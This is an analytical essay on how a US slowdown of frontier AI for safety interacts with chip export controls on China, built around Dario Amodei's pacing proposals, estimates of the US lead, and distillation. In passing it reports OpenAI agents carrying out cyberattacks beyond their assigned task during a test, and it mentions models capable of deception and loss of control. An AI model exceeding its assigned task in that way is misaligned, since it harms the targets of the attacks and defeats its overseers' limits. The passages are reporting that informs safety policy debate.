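# Does slowing frontier AI for safety conflict with US chip controls on China?

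## What the two policies are and where they could conflict

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. Two aims dominate the American debate about it. Some people want the United States to slow its development so that safety work can keep up. Many people, including some of the same ones, want to deny China the advanced chips that AI runs on so that Chinese companies do not take the lead. The US government has used export rules to pursue the second aim since October 2022, but it has never adopted a slowdown.

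Slowing frontier AI and restricting China's access to chips are in tension. A country that slows down gives its rival time to catch up, and a government that cuts off a rival's chips is in a weak position to ask that rival to slow down too. But the United States may have enough of a lead to slow down only because of the chip controls. How much the two policies conflict depends on what the controls do and what kind of slowdown people mean.

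### Compute, and why governments reach for chips

Compute is the processing power, mainly from AI chips, that developers use to train and run models. During training, the chips process an enormous amount of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Training a larger model or using more data takes more FLOP. Inference is running the finished model. Each answer takes far less compute than a training run, but Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that inference as a whole already used most of the world's AI compute. Training and inference use largely the same chips, so a country short of chips has trouble both building capable models and serving them to many users.

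Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people. Governments target chips because data, code and trained models are files, which are easy to copy and cannot be taken back once they leak. A chip is a physical object that only one company can hold at a time. Sastry and colleagues add that outsiders can detect the data centres used for large-scale training, which hold thousands of chips and need a large power supply, and that an inspector can count the chips and work out how much computation they can do.

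Leading chips also come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Gregory Allen, an adviser at the Washington think tank CSIS, said that the largest AI data centre in March 2025 held more than 200,000 chips and that leading chips cost $25,000 to $60,000 each. A cluster that large is hard to hide, even though small shipments of chips can be smuggled across a border.

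Chip controls still have gaps. A Chinese company can rent chips in a data centre abroad and use them over the internet (remote access) without importing anything. It can also train its own model on the outputs of a more capable one (distillation), and use better algorithms to get more out of each chip.

### The chip controls, from October 2022 to January 2025

The restrictions began before 2022. The first Trump administration blocked the sale of EUV machines to China, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, never received the one it had reportedly ordered in April 2018. According to Allen, this kept SMIC at the "7 nanometre" generation of chips for years, well behind TSMC.

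The United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, then argued in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that for advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, issued the first broad rules. Its officials quoted Sullivan's phrase when they explained their new approach at a briefing, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022).

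The rules of October 7, 2022 required exporters to get a licence before sending chips above a set performance level, supercomputer parts or advanced chipmaking equipment to China. Officials would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories making advanced chips (processors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, with separate limits for memory). Americans also needed a licence to help such factories. The stated purpose was military, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) cites concerns about weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions, autonomous weapons and human rights abuses.

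The 2022 rule judged a chip partly by how fast it exchanged data with other chips, and Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) dropped that test. It kept the performance threshold and added one for performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area, to prevent further workarounds. It also required licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters in China, so that they could no longer get around the controls by buying through foreign subsidiaries. The purpose was still to hold back China's military, though the bureau now discussed AI's military uses at length. It only asked for comments on remote access.

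The export control package of December 2, 2024 targeted China's ability to make its own chips. It covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that face special export restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists two main objectives. The first is to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare, and the second is to impair China's domestic chip industry.

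Such controls only work if allied suppliers join in, since China could otherwise buy Dutch or Japanese machines. The 2024 package therefore claimed US authority over certain foreign-made tools containing any amount of US-origin chips. Japan and the Netherlands got exemptions and were expected to issue related rules in return, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024).

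The last step of the period, on January 13, 2025, extended licensing to much of the rest of the world. Most countries would get an allocation of chips, with close allies exempt. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, starting with those trained on 10²⁶ FLOP or more. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI in the United States and closely allied countries, and spoke of a duty to "preserve and extend American AI leadership". The rule never took full effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that the bureau later told its officials not to enforce it, and chip policy has since changed under President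 Trump.

In just over two years, the stated purpose of the controls widened from weapons to AI itself. None of the four announcements lists gaining time for domestic safety work as a reason for the controls. The goal of a lead "as large as possible" also sets no point at which the lead is large enough to give some of it up by slowing down.

### Four kinds of slowdown

"Slowing down" covers at least four policies, and they have very different effects on a race with China.

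A pause is a complete but temporary stop to the training of more capable models. The best-known call for one came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Thousands of people signed the letter, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no major laboratory stopped.

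A compute cap allows training only below a ceiling, set in FLOP per training run or in number of chips. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A cap at that threshold would prohibit those runs. Because algorithms improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year, so a fixed ceiling slows progress but doesn't stop it.

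A third policy would limit the use of AI for AI research. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, speeding up progress. This is one of two developments that hardened the views of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Such a limit is much harder to check than a cap on compute, because inference used to design the next model runs on the same chips as inference used to answer customers, and the two look alike from outside the building. Checking the limit requires someone inside the company, which is one argument for the permanent outside evaluators that Amodei proposes.

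Finally, a company can delay release, holding a finished model back from the public for testing while development continues. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". A delay protects the public from a bad product but does little about accidents before release. The Indian Express gives one such accident as Amodei's other reason for concern. During a test, OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task.

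Amodei uses the term "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Caps on compute and limits on AI research are both ways of pacing. The four policies can affect the US lead differently. If Chinese developers keep advancing at the normal American speed, a six-month pause shortens the US lead by six months, and so does a year at half speed. A release delay does not slow development, and it may even help preserve the lead, because Chinese companies cannot distil a model they cannot access.

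### Where the two aims could conflict

People who think the policies conflict make three separate claims, and often run them together:

1. Slowing gives away the lead that the controls protect.
2. Controls feed a race that makes slowing impossible.
3. Controls destroy the trust that a joint slowdown needs.

The most familiar claim is about the lead, the number of months by which the best US models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. The title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes the objection to using up that lead plain. Amodei partly agrees. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he thinks the democracies can pace themselves only within the lead, because Chinese projects would move ahead if US companies slowed down by more than that. But the claim holds against a modest slowdown only if the lead is short and Chinese progress doesn't depend on American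 progress. The second condition is doubtful, because trailing developers gain a good deal from the leader's work through distillation, published ideas, cheaper data and theft (fast-following), and a slower leader gives them less to follow.

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that chip controls give both governments a motive to race, creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. Washington believes that whoever first builds AI with general human-level abilities gains a decisive advantage, so it cuts off China's chips. Beijing then has reason to fear the same outcome, and neither government will consider cooperating to slow down. Allen disputes part of this account. He agrees that the controls made China want its own chip industry more, but argues that this need not mean faster progress, since China rose just as quickly in solar cells and electric cars, where the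 United States applied no controls. American companies also race each other for customers, and would continue to do so without chip controls. The controls may well make the race worse, but it seems too strong to say they make a slowdown impossible.

The claim about trust applies only to a slowdown that China joins. An essay in The Cairo Review argues that no global safety rules can work without China, and that US blacklists already make it harder for Chinese AI organisations to attend international conferences. It suggests easing some controls, such as those on inference hardware, to build confidence. Chinese reactions to Amodei's September 2026 essay lend this some support. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted by the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered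 the Hardest Test*. Rivals would need less trust if they could verify that the other side was keeping to agreed limits, but they would still have to trust each other enough to let inspectors in.

The opposite view to all three is that controls create the lead that makes slowing down feasible. There is decent evidence that chips matter to the lead. Allen calls the gap in computing resources almost certainly the largest single US advantage, and cites the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek, who complained in 2024 that his problem was the ban on chips and had never been money. The Cairo Review counters that DeepSeek built advanced models anyway. It did, but it may have built them months later than it would have with more chips. The argument is weaker on whether anyone would use the lead for safety. A government or a group of companies would have to decide to do that, and nothing in the export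 rules requires it.

### Four possible positions

A person can favour or oppose each policy, which gives four combinations.

| | Restrict chips to China | Do not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Slow frontier AI | Dario Amodei | The essay in The Cairo Review (nearest fit) |
| Do not slow | Jake Sullivan (by implication) | Donald Trump (loose fit) |

Only Amodei has endorsed both policies in his own words. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The Cairo Review quotes his late 2024 essay, in which he favoured "blocking or delaying adversaries' access to key resources like chips and semiconductor equipment". Kumari reports that he still wants such restrictions.

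The other three placements need some qualification. Sullivan did not discuss a slowdown in either of his statements on chips, so his placement is inferred from the fact that a slowdown would shrink a lead he wanted to be as large as possible. The Cairo Review essay calls for joint safety rules and looser controls, and it expresses regret that the two governments will not cooperate on slowing the race, but it does not call for a slower pace. Trump's opposition to slowing is clear enough from his remark, quoted by Kumari, that "whoever wins AI wins". His record on chips is mixed, since his administration has both blocked and allowed sales to China.

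## Dario Amodei's argument that chip controls make a slowdown affordable

Dario Amodei had worked out how the two policies fit together well before he called for a slowdown. He argues that a country level with its rival can't take time to be careful without falling behind, but that chip controls give the United States a larger lead, some of which it can use to make its own AI safe.

### Two years ahead, six months for safety

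In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei (2025) argued that the controls were still useful after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to American ones at a much lower cost. Many commentators in January 2025 thought those models had shown the controls were useless. Amodei said the cost of a given level of performance was already falling roughly fourfold a year, so a cheaper model was unsurprising. He also said DeepSeek's model was level with US models "7-10 months older", in a passage quoted in Kowatek's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. He argued that DeepSeek's further progress would depend on how many chips it could get.

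Amodei connected chip controls to safety a week later, when Jordan Schneider (2025) asked him on *ChinaTalk*, a podcast about China and technology, how someone who had warned about AI races for years could support the controls. Amodei replied that the two positions were not really opposed. He argued that if the United States and China are close to level in AI, both have strong economic and military reasons to keep going and little reason to stop. Opponents of American safety laws had been saying that China would jump ahead if the US slowed itself down, and he said this was "absolutely correct".

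Amodei argued that the US can stay ahead of China either by speeding up or by holding China back. Speeding up leaves less time to be careful, whereas export controls widen the gap without using up that time. He said that with a two-year lead, for example, the US could spend six months making sure that its own systems were safe and still be ahead. He was fairly tentative, acknowledging that the approach might be futile and that there were "real trade-offs".

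Amodei expected some chips to reach China despite the controls. He cited estimates that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips, some of them probably smuggled. But a million chips would cost close to $100 billion, and a purchase that large would be hard to hide. The controls should therefore have more effect as frontier training requires more chips. He also wanted the US to ban the H20, which Nvidia could still sell to China at the time. The H20 was unsuitable for training but good for inference, which developers increasingly used in making new models.

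Amodei accepted that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but he thought the critical period would come between 2026 and 2030, so a temporary advantage would be enough. He was not very worried about remote access, because a provider can cut off a rented chip immediately, while a chip in China can be used to train one model after another. But he thought the US would eventually have to stop remote access, at least on a large scale.

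Amodei had little hope of an agreement with China, because nothing binds two rival states the way a law can bind all the American companies at once. He guessed that treaties might make things 10% safer, and he thought that was worth having. For anything more, both governments would need compelling evidence that AI threatened every country. He told people who wanted a pause that their first job was to produce that evidence.

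The weak point of the argument is its example, which uses round numbers Amodei chose to illustrate his reasoning. A week earlier, he had put the real gap at well under a year.

### From building the lead to using it

For some time Amodei put much more weight on gaining a lead over China than on using it to slow down. According to Puel's *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* (2026), in January 2026 he still thought that slowing AI was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. In May, his company, Anthropic, published *2028* (2026), which describes one scenario for that year in which democracies have a commanding lead and another in which China is close behind or ahead. The paper claims that the US and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by tightening chip controls, stopping distillation and speeding up their own adoption of AI, none of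 which is a slowdown.

The paper does repeat Amodei's premise about close races. It argues that if Chinese companies are level with US companies or just behind, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release models without proper safety work, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It adds that talks with China about safety are most likely to succeed when the US is far ahead.

Most of the paper's evidence concerns chips. It cites an analysis which found that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also argues that an advantage in computing power should grow, because companies discover better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. As AI systems do more of the research themselves, a company with more chips will also get more research done.

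That last mechanism is recursive self-improvement. By September, it and the attacks by OpenAI's agents had persuaded Amodei that capabilities had to grow more slowly. That conclusion is in tension with the May paper, because a limit on AI doing AI research would restrict one of the main ways the US turns its chips into a longer lead.

In his September essay, Amodei also explained why he had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He thought researchers could have done little with the extra time in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying the dangers then would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

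The essay proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
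3. The US and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Alongside his slowdown plan, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). His position on remote access is clearly tougher than it was in 2025. He wrote that these measures, if the US carries them out well, should "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026).

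The controls matter most in the second step, when American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not. The third step would, in principle, remove the need for a lead. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Amodei as accepting that global pacing "will require cooperation with China". Beijing has so far treated the plan as an attempt to contain China.

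### Five principles and a six-week delay

In the September essay, Amodei did not specify what a government would require. On November 30, 2026, he published a second part with five principles for legislation. The details below come partly from summaries in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would have to assess a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before release. They would disclose serious incidents to the public.
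2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block training and internal use as well as sales.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law would require what Anthropic has already promised to do.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one.
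5. **Pacing.** The government would block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The speed limit is the most specific of these. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would keep AI development from accelerating out of control and give people time to study a model before it helps design its successor. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own models, with an exemption for safety research.

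Anthropic has also slowed down a little. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse.

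One purpose of the delay is to protect the new model's weights from theft. This helps the US lead as well as safety, because a Chinese developer that stole the weights would catch up immediately, even if it had few chips for training.

Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", and he still links pacing to chips. The third step in his second essay is to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", and he asks Congress for three bills intended to restrain China.

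### Is the lead large enough?

The 2025 example looks optimistic compared with Amodei's own figures. The last column shows how much of each lead a six-month slowdown would use up if Chinese developers kept the same pace.

| Statement | Lead | Share used by six months |
|---|---|---|
| Essay on DeepSeek, January 2025 | 7–10 months | 60–86% |
| ChinaTalk example, February 2025 | 24 months (hypothetical) | 25% |
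| Anthropic's paper, May 2026 | 12–24 months (a goal) | 25–50% |
| Second pacing essay, November 2026 | Rarely more than 6–12 months | At least 50%, possibly all |

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage containing the November figure. The figures don't all measure the same thing, because the first compares a single Chinese model with older American ones. Outside estimates of the lead vary too. But Amodei doesn't suggest in any of these statements that the US has ever had a two-year lead.

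In the September essay, Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of safety work, but he also holds that the democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. A lead of 6 to 12 months would allow at most one extra year, and only if they gave up the whole lead. Even the 12 to 24 months in the May paper would only just cover the year or two he hopes for, and would also use up the whole lead. So the extra time has to come from controls that keep widening the gap or from China slowing down as well.

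Pacing also differs from his example, in which the US gives up six months of its lead only once. A permanent speed limit uses up some of the lead every year. Suppose a company finishes two frontier models a year and waits 60 to 90 days each time. The waits add up to four to six months a year. The US would lose less of its lead than that, perhaps much less, because the company's staff would keep working and could still use older models. But if it did lose four to six months a year, and China's speed did not change, a lead of 6 to 12 months would last one to three years. Amodei thinks AI will matter most for geopolitics over the next three to five years.

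So a lot depends on whether the controls widen the lead. Amodei's estimates do not show the lead growing between January 2025 and November 2026, although the controls were in place in some form throughout. Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese companies kept up by exploiting loopholes and distilling American models. That may well be right. Chinese executives complain about the shortage of chips, and the lead might have shrunk without the controls. But if people attribute a short lead to weak enforcement and a long one to strong enforcement, they cannot judge whether the policy works from the size of the lead alone. Amodei needs evidence that closing a particular loophole sets Chinese developers back by months.

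Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the Substack thezvi, is more optimistic than Amodei about the size of the US lead. In particular, he doubts that China would advance the frontier much if American companies stopped. If he is right, a slowdown would reduce the lead by less than a simple count of months implies.

### Would American companies use it for safety?

Suppose the US lead over China is long enough to allow a slowdown. That lead doesn't depend on any single company, so if Anthropic stops for six weeks and Google and OpenAI don't, it shrinks by at most the gap between Anthropic and its nearest American rival. Anthropic would mainly give up its own commercial position.

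Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is 12 to 23% of a national lead of 6 to 12 months, but it is most of a company's lead over a rival two months behind. Chip controls do nothing about this race between American companies. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models in roughly the six weeks before the essay, according to Freedom Bunker.

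This rivalry has affected Anthropic's own rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

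Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries, and it is sensible for a single company, because a careful developer that stops while others continue may just lose its influence. But if every company adopted the rule, only the leader could pause in a close race, and often nobody would, so the US could be a year ahead of China and still use none of that year for safety.

The record since then is mixed. Anthropic did delay its next model by six weeks, and it had earlier held back Mythos, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that holding Mythos back probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability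 to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. WPXI reports that METR's researchers attribute much of the acceleration to AI itself. A six-week delay is small compared with that acceleration.

Tech Trenches doubts that anyone outside Anthropic can check the delay. The company had not published the original start date, and it decides when the safety work is good enough. It also decides what counts as safety research rather than capabilities research, a distinction the 14-day rule depends on. The blog accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had told investors in an October filing that it was delaying pretraining by "more than a month", and false statements in such a filing carry legal risk.

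Embedded evaluators should be able to settle some of these doubts, since they could see the training schedule and the reasons for changing it. Anthropic has begun working with them. But Mowshowitz thinks the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Amodei's main answer to rivalry between US companies is legislation. He argued on ChinaTalk that a law can hold them all to the same standard, and later, in a June 2026 essay, he proposed regulating frontier AI as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. If every US company had to wait 60 days, none would lose ground to another by waiting. Chip controls cannot replace such a law, which is the strongest part of his case and, I think, the only part that would let US companies use the national lead to take time for safety.

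### Is a lead worth so much?

Amodei's argument assumes that a Chinese lead would be terrible. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls that claim "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei warns that China could dominate the democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. But drones also require factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers, and a country can have the best model without having the best army. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is, and whether it would last beyond the next model release.

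He also finds a contradiction between Amodei's fear that AI systems will escape human control and his assumption, when writing about China, that the same systems will obey the Chinese state.

Amodei's position answers some of this. He expects Chinese projects to run the risks of losing control that American companies are trying to avoid, so he does not assume their systems will be obedient. The May paper also gives an example of a dangerous lead. If a Chinese company had built Mythos first, the Chinese government would have had first use of a system that finds software vulnerabilities and combines them into attacks. That is the kind of specific advantage Bauschard asks for, although it falls well short of military domination.

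If a Chinese lead of a few months would do little harm, as this objection holds, the US has less reason for chip controls, but also less reason to limit a slowdown to the size of its lead. Bauschard does not go that far, and agrees that the US cannot simply stop while China continues.

His other warning, which is harder for Amodei to answer, is that Chinese leaders might see a growing American lead as a reason to act before they lose the chance, for instance against Taiwan or American AI projects. In Amodei's argument, a longer lead always makes the US safer because it leaves more time to be careful. If a longer lead also makes an attack more likely, at some point extending it stops being worthwhile, and Amodei does not say where that point is.

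### Does the plan mainly help Anthropic?

Anthropic would gain from much of what Amodei proposes. Its models compete with cheaper Chinese ones, and Global Times quotes a Chinese technology commentator who attributes his views on China to commercial interests. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Hot Air says that many of the outside evaluators belong to a movement with close financial and personal ties to the company.

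Anthropic listed on the stock market on November 19, in the largest initial public offering on record, and published the second essay eleven days later. Its shares rose 15.9% the day the essay appeared. The rise is weaker evidence of investors' reaction than it looks, because a major index was adding the stock at the same time and index funds had to buy it. Still, investors clearly did not regard the delay as a disaster.

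The proposals would restrict Anthropic too. Regulators could block its models, and a waiting period could hurt it more than its rivals if it is ahead and relies more than they do on AI to do its research. On the other hand, a rule that slows every company equally tends to keep the leader in front, and a large company can afford lawyers and auditors that a new one cannot.

None of this is evidence for or against the argument itself. It is more relevant to who should decide how fast to develop frontier AI. Karpf is willing to assume that Amodei is sincere, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei partly agrees, saying that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. But until Congress passes a law, each company sets its own pace.

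### Would he accept a pause that included China?

Amodei rejects a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are very large, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns China, so Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it bound every relevant country. He suspects the answer is no and would like Amodei to defend that view openly, without relying on China.

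In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said the evidence of danger was nowhere near strong enough to persuade two superpowers to give up the technology or pause for a time, but that truly compelling evidence might change that. This suggests he could accept a temporary joint pause under some conditions. He was speaking before the events of 2026 and has not said whether they amount to such evidence.

The purpose of the chip controls depends on whether Amodei would accept a joint pause with China. If he would, the controls are a way to gain time until a pause is possible, and whether they make China less willing to agree matters a great deal. If he would refuse even with China's agreement, then fear of China is not what keeps him from stopping, and a longer lead would not make him more likely to support a pause. Some of his critics would not be satisfied either way. Representative Greg Casar, quoted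 in Common Dreams, wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control and has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to impose one.

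## How much of the lead a US slowdown would cost

Chinese AI companies get part of their speed from following American ones, but Amodei's limit on pacing assumes they would keep up that speed if American companies slowed down. In late 2026, ChinaTalk published an analysis of what would happen to Chinese AI if the US slowed down alone. It combined other researchers' work on how the US might slow down with an estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, of how much Chinese companies gain by copying American models. The analysis concluded that a slowdown would reduce the US lead by less than many people expect. If so, the US could regulate frontier AI without waiting for an agreement with China.

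### How far behind Chinese models are

The usual measurement of the US lead comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score, so researchers can compare when US and Chinese models reached a given level. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

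Scores for individual models are much less certain than the average. OpenAI's o3 came out in April 2025 and scored 146.8. Five months later, in September, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was still slightly behind, at 145.3. But Epoch's confidence interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, and at the top of that range it would have beaten GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August and which scored 150.

Epoch also dates models by their public release, which probably makes the US lead look shorter than it is. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, as Anthropic did with Mythos, while there is some evidence that Chinese companies rush theirs out. The ChinaTalk analysis adds two months for this, which puts the real lead at about nine months. The two months are a personal estimate and aren't included in the headline figure of six to seven months.

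Government testers estimate that leading Chinese models are about four to eight months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in 2026 that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV. Its examples included DeepSeek V4 Pro. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model and put it about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI found that the model nearly matched the best American ones in mathematics but did worse in cybersecurity, software development and abstract reasoning.

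The testers don't agree on the trend either. The British institute thinks the gap has narrowed since 2025, when it was six to ten months, while CAISI thinks it is widening. An independent index from Artificial Analysis shows it roughly steady. The methods give such different results that a change of a month or two in any single estimate means very little.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index appears to contradict all of them. It describes the gap as having "effectively closed", with the top US model ahead by 2.7% in March, according to MeriTalk's *US-China AI Model Gap Narrows as US Leads in Data Centers*. War on the Rocks traces the figure to the Arena leaderboard, where the gap was 17% in 2023. Arena ranks models by which answers users prefer, and users may see little difference between two good answers to an ordinary question even when one model is far better at difficult work. Converting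 Arena's percentage gap into months would also require knowing how quickly the leading models' scores rise.

By late November the gap seemed more likely to grow. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes estimates that it could reach nine months, compared with three to six months in September, as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and find it harder to copy American models. At the time, the best public US model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model scored 47.

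### What compute and copying contribute

Without distilling US models, Chinese companies would probably be much further behind. In an IFP estimate described by ChinaTalk, the top US companies have access to roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage should give the US a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one that Epoch measures. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the benefit of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

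Distillation can save so much because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes a huge number of attempts at solving problems and training strengthens whatever worked. American companies devote more than half of their computing resources to reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A Chinese developer can train on American models' successful answers and skip much of the trial and error.

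IFP based its estimate partly on experiments with DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. In these experiments, developers train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers and measure how much it improves. In one case reported by the Hindustan Times, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

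That is a large effect, but it is weak evidence for an estimate of 6.5 months for a whole country. DeepSeek was copying its own model, with full access to the reasoning. Mathematics is also unusually easy to train on because a computer can check the answers. A small model that starts from a low score has more room to improve than one near the frontier. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the evidence is scarce and that other estimates, though mostly in the same general range, vary a lot.

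Saif Khan, a former US official who helped develop the chip controls, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. His estimate supports IFP's, but it isn't independent evidence. ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* mentions that he founded a think tank affiliated with IFP.

Some researchers think people exaggerate how much distillation helps Chinese companies. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that training on frontier models' outputs gives a new model an excellent start in reasoning, but argues that distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Brookings also argues that it can't fully explain how Chinese companies built world-class models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as very uneven. A company that has no training process for a particular skill can gain a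 lot from a little copied data, but most distillation is routine work such as cleaning up existing data.

Although 13 minus 6.5 matches the measured gap, that does not settle this dispute. The gap would be the same if Chinese companies gained only three months from distillation and another three and a half from using their chips more efficiently. The split matters a great deal for a slowdown. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to copy but would keep their own efficiency improvements.

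But distillation is only one form of fast-following, which ChinaTalk calls "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind others. American companies pay a premium for new datasets and for reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Months later, sellers offer many of them for much less. Epoch AI describes how ideas also spread through gossip, researchers changing jobs, and attempts to reconstruct results from public information. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. ChinaTalk's author therefore suspects that fast-following as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

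### What halving US compute would cost

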